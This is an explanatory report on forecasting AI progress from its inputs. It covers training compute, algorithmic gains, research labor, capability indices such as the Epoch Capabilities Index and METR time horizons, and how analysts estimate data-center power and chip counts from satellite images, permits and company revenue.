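# Forecasting AI progress from compute, algorithms and researchers

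## What it means to forecast AI from its inputs

To forecast AI progress from inputs, analysts measure what goes into making AI systems, chiefly computing power, better methods and research work. They project those quantities forward and estimate what systems will result, roughly as agricultural economists forecast a harvest from acreage and fertilizer. Other forecasters poll experts or extend a line through past test scores. Extending a line is simple because it doesn't require explaining why the scores rose, but for the same reason, forecasters who rely on it can't tell when one of the causes is about to run short or speed up. Measuring inputs can provide some warning, because large data centers take a year or more to build and an analyst who counts construction sites can see part of next year's computing power today.

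In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) separate two questions: how much computing power will exist at a given date, and what capabilities it will make possible. They call the second question hard to answer, but find the first more tractable because computing power has grown fairly steadily for a decade or longer.

### What AI companies use compute for

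Compute is the amount of calculation available or used. AI companies use it to train models, run experiments, and perform inference, which means running a finished model to produce output.

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the network makes predictions about text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error. Each prediction and adjustment requires arithmetic across the network, and the cycle repeats over trillions of pieces of data. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organizations, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then refines the model. Much of it is reinforcement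 learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more likely.

Analysts count this arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP) and call the total for one model its training compute. Companies own many types of chips, so analysts convert them to a common unit called the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip from 2022. By Nvidia's specification, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the number precision common in training. A chip that performs twice as many counts as two H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough because chips also differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data. A set of 100,000 H100-equivalents running for 90 days at 40% of top speed performs about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Bengio and colleagues put the largest training runs up to 2025 at somewhat more than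 10^26 FLOP.

Before a company starts a run of that size, its researchers test ideas by comparing small models that differ in one respect. They repeat the promising comparisons at larger sizes, because some gains vanish as models grow. This experiment compute is large and easy to overlook. According to Bengio and colleagues, research and development accounts for most of AI companies' compute spending, so the number of chips a company has is, by itself, a poor guide to the size of its next model.

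Inference uses little compute per answer, but the total grows with every question users ask. The compute per answer has also risen, because developers now train models to write long chains of intermediate reasoning before they reply. Inference also overlaps with training, since in reinforcement learning the model must run inference to produce the attempts that are then rewarded.

### The three inputs and how they connect

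The first input is compute, and the second is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let a model reach the same capability with less compute. Bengio and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which beat the company's earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of tests although OpenAI likely trained it with less compute. Genewein and colleagues write that most algorithmic progress comes from many small changes, and little from rare breakthroughs.

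The third input is research labor, the work of the people who find these improvements and, increasingly, of the AI systems that help them. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the group with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This compares two AI models on a single task, so it does not measure the full labor uplift, which is how many times faster AI tools make researchers' own work. Labor uplift also would not equal the speed-up of AI progress, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

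Many accounts also include data as an input, and Bengio and colleagues list it with compute and algorithms where others would list labor. By their figures, training datasets have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Forecasters who work from inputs tend to give data a smaller role, partly because larger training runs use more of it anyway and partly because developers can now use compute to generate synthetic data. Data could still become a bottleneck, and some experts doubt that there will be enough good data after 2030.

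The inputs affect one another. Researchers use experiment compute to find better algorithms, which produce more capable models from the same training compute, and those models then do some of the research. If the models contribute enough, capability could grow faster each year. Genewein and colleagues leave this possibility open because nobody knows at what point delays and shortages would slow the loop. Much depends on whether additional labor can make up for scarce experiment compute.

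### Effective compute

To put compute and algorithms on one scale, forecasters use effective compute: training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain from better algorithms.

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic gain since a base year

Suppose a company's largest training run uses 10^26 FLOP this year and 4 × 10^26 next year, and next year's methods need a third as much compute to reach a given capability. Next year's model should then be as good as one trained with this year's methods on 12 × 10^26 FLOP. Training compute has grown fourfold, while effective compute, which also accounts for better methods, has grown twelvefold. The threefold efficiency gain may combine several improvements, each with its own compute multiplier, the factor by which it increases effective compute. For example, multipliers of 1.2, 1.25 and 2 give a threefold gain if the improvements do not overlap.

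These numbers are illustrative, because the real rates are uncertain and small differences compound. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to 10. They warn that the true rate could be significantly larger or smaller. Bengio and colleagues give yearly growth of 5 times for the training compute of the largest models and 2 to 6 times for algorithms, which together imply growth of 10 to 30 times a year. Over five years, that compounds to a factor of between 100,000 and about 24 million.

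The multiplication also rests on assumptions that can fail. One is that an algorithmic gain is the same at every size of training run, but some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning their benefit changes as the run grows. Another is that older methods would have reached the same result with enough compute, but some new methods bring abilities that the old ones might never have reached. The multiplication also leaves out compute used when a model is run after training, which has supplied a growing share of recent improvement. Effective compute can still be useful to a forecaster despite these limits, as long as it tracks what models can do.

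### Scoring what models can do

Checking that requires a measure of capability. Single benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) work poorly because new models reach the top of most of them within a few years or even months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to combine many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI models, chips, data centers and companies, maintains this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

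The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets it out, every model has a capability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores change around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks in the index, both have a difficulty of about 145, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that moves from 140 to 150 on the index should climb from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark results. It sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a score with a 90% interval.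 If the scores also used compute, they could not be used to test whether compute predicts capability.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number captures a model's capability. They found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one involving images, than their overall scores predicted. The index also measures only the narrow range of skills its benchmarks test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two models at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

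The other common measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of their successful attempts to get each task's length. It then has each model attempt each task six times, fits a curve of the chance of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

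People often misread the figure. A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a capable newcomer two hours. The model usually finishes such tasks several times faster than people do. The figure doesn't show that the model can do any two hours of an employee's work, because the tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and the newcomer lacks the background a colleague would have. The success rate is also an average across tasks. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

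*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. By May 2026 the tasks were too easy for the best models, and METR marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The models did worse on the ones that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that when the models were asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

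The time horizon is more reliable for some forecasts than for others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. That is about 1.2 doublings, so it would move a predicted date by about five months if the doubling time is four months, or eight months if it is seven, which is tolerable for most purposes. More awkwardly, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found, in data on 228 tasks and 26 models, that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes.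 A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

The two measures largely agree. Ho and colleagues could predict the logarithm of a model's time horizon from its capability score with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that when the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. But this agreement doesn't establish how much ability a point represents. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark data can show which of two models is better but not by how much, because a small gain in score may be a large gain in real ability, or the reverse. Epoch AI intends equal gains on its index to be equally impressive, but adds that other things people care about need not rise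 in step with it. If the essay is right, we can still test a forecast that models will reach a certain score by a certain year, but whether progress has doubled in speed depends on the choice of scale.

### Who makes the estimates

Besides Epoch AI and METR, a few other groups appear often in this field. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, builds models that use such measurements to predict when AI milestones will arrive. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the project has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, sells estimates of chip production and data-center capacity, mostly to investors and the industry. Governments also have their own institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and, with the Canadian research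 institute Mila, provides the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*.

Few of these groups are fully independent of the companies they study. Google DeepMind funded the research behind the ECI, although Epoch AI owns and runs the index independently. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR was not paid, but Anthropic gave it access to the model and some information, and could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

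Companies disclose little about any of the inputs, even to evaluators they invite in. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Most published figures for chips, training runs and algorithmic gains are therefore estimates by outsiders, who start from what a company cannot easily hide, such as a data center's buildings and power lines.

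## Measuring data centers from satellite images and permits

Large AI data centers are hard to hide because almost all the electricity they use turns into heat, and the heat has to go outdoors. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard cabinet of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data center. Fans and air conditioners can't remove that much heat, so liquid carries it away from the chips, and large cooling machines outside the building release it. An analyst with a good satellite image can count those machines and estimate how much electricity the chips inside could use.

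Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to measure 99 AI data centers for a public database. It counts buildings as one data center if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometers, and share a chip owner or an operator. For each site, the database gives a dated history of IT power (the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment), compute in H100-equivalents, and capital cost.

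### Finding a site and dating its construction

Epoch AI's analysts usually learn of a site from a company announcement, a news story or someone else's database, and then look for it in satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and saw that the buildings on it looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. When images aren't enough to locate a site, they search for permits and other documents that might contain its address.

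Cooling machines, backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. The cooling machines look like boxes with fans on top and stand around the building or on its roof. The generators, usually diesel, stand in rows alongside it. The substation, which connects the site to the grid, looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables, though in China it is often inside its own building.

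The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains in more detail how to read the images. For example, generators have no fans, and a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. Images with 50-centimeter pixels show most of the features, but some cooling units have fans so small that counting them requires pixels smaller than 30 centimeters. The study's author helped annotate images for Epoch AI's database, so the two efforts aren't independent.

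Analysts date the construction by comparing images taken over months or years. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-meter pixels, enough to show when a company clears land and puts up buildings. It's harder to tell when a building starts operating, because the company can install the chips months after the building is finished.

At Stargate Abilene, an eight-building site in Texas where OpenAI uses chips owned by Oracle, analysts combined satellite images with a regulatory filing and a statement from Oracle. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first building's full operation to about September 26, 2025, when an image showed a complete building with cars parked neatly beside it. The second building still had trucks and construction equipment around it, and the analysts dated it to December from a filing with a Texas regulator. The third and fourth looked complete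 in March 2026, but in late April Oracle stated that only 200 megawatts (MW) were operational, enough for two buildings, so the analysts moved the date for the second pair to May. At Huawei's Horinger site in China, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* treats colored smears over the cooling fans as a sign of operation, since a turning fan blurs in the image.

Images can also show that a company's account is wrong. In April 2025 Khazna, a data-center developer in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its Ajman data center were complete. But the Federation of American Scientists found that an image from earlier that month showed bare ground where part of the foundation should have been, and that the steel was only nearing completion around August. Khazna first promised that the site would operate by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 as the date for the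 initial phase.

### Reading the permits

Permits show what a company plans to build, beyond what is already visible in satellite images. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center in the United States normally needs an air-quality permit, and the permit documents list the number and capacity of the generators. Companies often install enough backup power to run the whole site at its peak, in which case the generators' total capacity gives the site's peak power. But Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes far below peak power, increasingly so at the largest sites. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. For the Goodnight data center in Texas, Epoch AI also used a tax abatement agreement, in which a government lowers the taxes on a project.

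A company may also build more than its permits allow. In Memphis, the AI company xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center. Photographs taken from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35, according to the Federation of American Scientists. After residents complained, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. An analyst who estimated the site's power in April from the permit alone would have missed 20 of the 35 turbines.

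### From cooling machines to chips

Once analysts have identified and counted the cooling machines, they calculate how much computing equipment the machines could support:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area, using relationships found in the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI multiplies IT power by a second ratio to get the power of the whole facility, including the cooling equipment. The default ratio is 1.2 for companies with efficient buildings, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.

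The next step is to work out how many chips that power could run:

chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the parts of an AI server other than its chips, such as memory and networking, and IT overhead covers computing equipment outside those servers. The analysts seldom know which chips a building contains, so they infer the type from estimates of what the owner had bought by then, allowing three months between sale and use.

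A building with 100 MW of IT power can run about 47,900 Nvidia B200 chips in GB200 NVL72 servers. Each chip uses up to 1,200 watts, according to Nvidia's specifications. The two overheads for these servers multiply to 1.74, so each chip accounts for 1,200 × 1.74 = 2,088 watts, and 100 million watts divided by 2,088 is about 47,900.

To convert chips to H100-equivalents, Epoch AI compares their top speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, which it believes most of the largest training runs now use. Nvidia's data sheet lists about 10^16 operations per second for a B200, but that figure assumes the chip skips zeros, a shortcut that training rarely uses, so Epoch AI halves it. The building's 47,900 chips, at 5 × 10^15 operations per second each, can therefore perform about 2.4 × 10^20 operations per second. An H100 performs 1.979 × 10^15 at the same precision, twice its speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so the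 building holds about 121,000 H100-equivalents.

The cost model is simpler. Epoch AI assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. Our 100 MW building would cost about $3.8 billion. The model uses the same rate for every site and every type of chip, because the price of AI chips per watt has hardly changed. It doesn't account for local wages, tax breaks or any discount the buyer negotiated.

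The compute estimate depends heavily on the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* assigns 79 MW to each of the site's five existing and planned buildings. The first, which opened in 2024, holds an estimated 40,000 H100-equivalents. The fourth, expected in 2028, should hold about 300,000 because newer chips do far more computation per watt.

A wrong guess about the chips can make a compute estimate wrong even when the power estimate is right. In November 2026, Epoch AI revised its estimate of the mix of chips at Huawei's Wuhu site, according to *AI data centers updates*, the log of changes to its database. The power estimate only fell from 199 to 197 MW, but the compute estimate fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents.

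### Checking the estimates

The closest match between Epoch AI's cooling model and an official document is for a Google building in Omaha. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Using these figures, the model predicted a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

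This is good evidence that the model can estimate cooling capacity from fans, but weaker evidence about the chips' power use. Even with an overhead of 1.2, the formula would convert 210.5 MW of cooling to about 175 MW of IT power, while Epoch AI lists only 79 MW for each Omaha building. An analyst with only the fan count would have overestimated the building's IT power by a factor of more than two, because Google seems to have installed much more cooling than the listed computers need.

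For Abilene, Epoch AI drew on six sources, including direct reports of power capacity and its own cooling and chip models. These put total facility power at between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. In September 2026 Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings with a total of 618 MW, or 103 MW each. That agrees with the IT power in the database and, after allowing for cooling and other overhead, with the 147 MW estimate. But as Epoch AI notes, the developer, Crusoe, had already reported 103 MW per building, so Oracle's statement mainly confirms an earlier disclosure.

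Satellite estimates can be compared with company figures at another Memphis site, the newer Colossus 2, because its owner's parent company, SpaceX, described it in a filing for investors. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports 121 cooling units there in September 2025, enough for about 200 MW. The filing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 chips using 210 MW. By June 2026, the cooling equipment suggested about 850 MW of IT power, about 10% less than the 946 MW implied by the filing.

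In all of Epoch AI's checks, the cooling model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference values. This somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because the analysts had adjusted it to fit the same data. Specifications suggest that a machine's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Overall, Epoch AI judges that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that means an 80% chance that the true value is between 71 and 140 MW.

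Those error ranges assume that the analysts have identified the cooling machines correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. Evaporating water removes much more heat than blowing air over a coil, so the model's estimate of the cooling from each fan was far too high, and its estimate for the building came to 1.5 gigawatts (GW). The analysts realized that this was impossible for a building of that size, and later found the cause. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the building at 369 MW of IT power. A similar mistake that inflated an estimate by half might have looked plausible and gone unnoticed.

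### What images and permits miss

Satellite images can't show who uses a data center's chips. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their compute from other companies, and the terms for a particular site are often secret. Colossus 1 still belongs to xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports that Anthropic signed an agreement in May 2026 to use all of the site's compute. An analyst who assigned the chips to their owner would then have credited the wrong AI developer with about 276,000 H100-equivalents.

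Images also show a site's power capacity, which is higher than its actual use. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Heat-sensing satellites might eventually help measure actual use. The Federation of American Scientists points to HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, whose 3.5-meter pixels may be fine enough to show heat from individual buildings.

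The cooling model doesn't work for some designs. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly, but for now it has to use other methods for these buildings. Data centers under 100 MW are also easy to miss, because they attract little press coverage and may occupy part of an ordinary building. There are enough of them to hold a significant share of the world's AI compute.

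Plans can change even after construction begins. Crusoe cut its Goodnight project from seven buildings to as few as three or four. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, and the database now lists Microsoft as the user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that the Wisconsin site would be fully operational by September 2027. Microsoft has since redesigned most of the site, and the forecast has moved to the second quarter of 2028.

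In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking compute because they reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can still verify construction and give a broad estimate of capacity. Epoch AI's record supports this for construction and, more loosely, for power. Heim and Pilz's objection still holds for chips, since Epoch AI gets the chip type from company disclosures and sales data and can't use images to correct errors in those sources.

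### SemiAnalysis's private model

SemiAnalysis builds its data-center model from much the same evidence. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis tracks about 5,000 facilities, roughly fifty times as many as Epoch AI's database. The firm uses property records, permits, power data and documents obtained through public-records requests, and its software automatically scans new satellite images. This should make it better than Epoch AI at counting small sites. But only customers can see its estimates, so outsiders can't trace its errors as they can Epoch AI's.

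SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI ranked the largest sites differently in early 2026. SemiAnalysis put Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus, Ohio, in the top two places and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, in fourth. Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first site to reach 1 GW. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as one site. SemiAnalysis combined campuses that are linked by fast networks for training, while Epoch AI lists them separately.

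### Coverage and the growth of the largest site

As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the AI compute operating worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch calculates this share by comparing the compute at its sites with an estimate of total chip sales. Coverage has grown from 13 sites and about 15% when the database opened in November 2025. The interval is still too wide to estimate the world total by scaling up from these sites.

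The database is better suited to tracking the largest sites, because the analysts look for them first and they are the hardest to overlook. Epoch AI found that the compute of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth by a factor of 3.3 a year. This trend is based on only ten record-setting observations, each with some error. When the analysts randomly varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, most of the resulting growth factors fell between 2.3 and 5.1 a year.

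Power has grown more slowly than compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the largest site's IT power, or growth of about 2.3 times a year. The rest of the growth in compute, a factor of about 1.4 a year, comes from chips that do more calculation per watt. Sites also differ in calculation per watt, so their ranking can depend on whether they are compared by power or by compute. In Epoch AI's figures, New Carlisle has more power than Abilene (1,037 MW against 824 MW), but Abilene has more compute (1.02 million H100-equivalents against 818,000).

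Bengio and colleagues estimate that training runs grow about fivefold a year, faster than the largest site. The two rates can differ because a company may split a site between several jobs, train one model across several sites (which Epoch AI says is still uncommon), or make a run larger by training for longer.

Colossus 2 now holds the record, with 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which is close to the trend line. But judging from construction elsewhere, Epoch AI expected in June 2026 that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana to bring the record back to trend by early 2028.

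The record's return to trend now looks less certain. In October Epoch AI cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.67 million to 2.25 million H100-equivalents. The new figure is about half of what the trend line implies for late 2027. The return therefore depends mostly on Hyperion, which the June analysis projected would reach 3.7 million in January 2028.

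## Estimating chips and their uses from company accounts

Satellite images miss many smaller data centers and can't show which chips a building holds. Company accounts fill some of the gap. Publicly traded companies report their revenue regularly, so an analyst who knows roughly what a chip costs can estimate how many a company sold. Epoch AI uses variations of this approach for AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. It thinks all other AI chips together probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute.

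### From Nvidia's revenue to a chip count

Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the compute that Epoch AI tracks, and Nvidia gives investors the most detail. Every quarter it reports its data center revenue, separating compute (mostly chips and servers) from networking (the cables and switches that connect them). Compute revenue was $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025. Epoch AI removes a few percent for software and cloud services, then divides the rest among chip generations.

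Most of Nvidia's recent chip sales come from two generations: Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, and Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300. Nvidia doesn't regularly publish sales for each generation, but its executives tell investors a lot about them. Blackwell revenue was $11 billion in the quarter ending January 2025, about a third of data-center revenue, and made up nearly 70% of compute revenue in the next quarter.

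The last step is to divide each generation's revenue by its average price:

chips sold = hardware revenue × generation's share / average price

Nvidia seems to have stopped setting public list prices for its leading AI chips after the A100 of 2020, so Epoch AI relies on press reports, analysts' estimates and remarks by Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang. For 2025, it uses a price of $22,000 to $30,000 for a Hopper chip and $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200 in its most common type of server. The ranges are wide partly because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, so the revenue from those sales also covers the servers' other parts.

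Suppose Nvidia earns $30 billion from hardware in a quarter, two-thirds of it from Blackwell chips at $37,000 each and a third from Hopper chips at $25,600 each. It has then sold about 540,000 Blackwell chips and 390,000 Hopper chips. If Blackwell's true share was 60%, the counts would be about 486,000 and 469,000, so an error of about seven percentage points in the split changes the Hopper count by a fifth. To allow for such errors, Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times, drawing values at random from its range for each input. For the last quarter of 2024, it estimates 681,000 Hopper chips, with a 90% interval of 580,000 to 797,000.

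In late 2025, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, gave a rare check on such estimates when he said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips through October, excluding China. (His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because Nvidia counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.) Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its total is only 2% below Huang's, but its Blackwell count is 15% below. Because a Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times as much calculation as an H100, the model's total in H100-equivalents is about 7% below Huang's.

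The model may assign too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, although Nvidia's remarks about the split in 2025 were fairly specific. Epoch AI may also have set Blackwell's price too high, because it used the prices of the most common servers and Nvidia also sells cheaper versions, including the less powerful B100. Rounding can't explain the gap, because 2.54 million chips would have appeared on Huang's slide as about 5 million, not 6 million.

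The Hopper counts agree partly because Epoch AI used Huang's statement when it set its prices. Huang put revenue from the 4 million chips at $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion to Hopper, which would mean 5 million chips at that price. It therefore adjusted its prices for 2024 and 2025 upward, citing Huang's count and the possible revenue from servers. The Blackwell comparison is the better test, and it suggests that the count for one generation can easily be off by 15%, even for the best-documented company.

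### Google, Amazon and Huawei

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and doesn't disclose how many it has. It buys them from the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI's estimate starts from Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and networking was about $20 billion in 2025, of which about $13 billion came from custom chips, mostly Google's. Epoch AI could find Google's share for 2024 by subtracting what Meta spent, about $987 million, which Meta disclosed only because Broadcom's CEO sits on its board.

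The price of a TPU is also an estimate. Epoch AI adds up what the chip costs to make and assumes that Broadcom keeps about 60% of the sale price as gross profit, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,500. Epoch AI also considers margins of 50% and 65% plausible, which would give prices of $2,000 and about $2,860. Its central estimate for the seventh-generation TPU is $12,000, while one research firm put the price at $8,000 and an analyst put it at $13,000.

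Epoch AI first estimated the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from data centers. It estimates that two large sites held about a million of the chips at the end of 2025, and it scaled such figures up using rough guesses about the sites' share of the total. In January 2026 it published an estimate of 2.5 million chips and wrote in its database that it was relatively confident the total was above 2 million. In February Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million, so the estimate was 1.8 times as high as Amazon's figure. A million chips at the two sites is consistent with that figure, so the mistake was probably in the scaling. Epoch AI now uses Amazon's number.

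Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and chooses among other analysts' estimates. Estimates of 2025 sales of Huawei's newer chip, the Ascend 910C, range from about 300,000 (Bloomberg) to 653,000 (SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI settled on about 600,000 because SemiAnalysis gave much more detail. Cambricon, a smaller company, is easier to measure because its annual report gives the number of chips it sold.

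### How fast the total is growing

By the end of 2025, the companies had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that this total has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. It estimates that the compute sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, doubling every nine months. That is a factor of about 2.5 a year, down from roughly 6 in 2023.

The total can grow faster than sales for a while because sales surged in 2023 from a low base, so the older stock was small compared with each new year's sales. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the total tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were new that year. If sales grow 2.5 times in 2026, they will add another 33 million and bring the total to 53 million, 2.7 times the 2025 figure. The total's growth rate would move closer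 to 2.5 with each further year of sales growth at that rate. A forecaster who extended the 3.3 rate to the end of 2028 would therefore expect twice as much compute as steady sales growth would provide.

Sales growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI finds that the slowdown is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, from which Nvidia had recorded no revenue by July 2026. By contrast, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

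These figures are all based on chips' top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is a reasonable guide to training performance but a poorer one to inference. A chip running a model has to fetch the model's weights from memory repeatedly, and it can spend much of its time waiting for them. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent even though it has 141 gigabytes of memory and an H100 has only 80.

Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index in November 2026. According to its *Our latest work*, the index also takes account of memory and communication between chips. Using the index, Epoch AI found that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. A forecaster who assumed that this capacity grew only as fast as 8-bit compute would, after one year, underestimate how much work AI agents could do by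 a factor of about 1.8. The error would matter most in forecasts where AI agents do much of the research.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

A sold chip may not be running yet. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server maker, and the final buyer then needs weeks or months to install the chips. Because sales grow so fast, a short delay makes a large difference to how many chips are in operation. According to Epoch AI, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if the delay averages three months, but only about 12 million if it averages six.

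Most of the chips belong to five American companies known as hyperscalers: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI puts their share of compute at 71% in late 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total.

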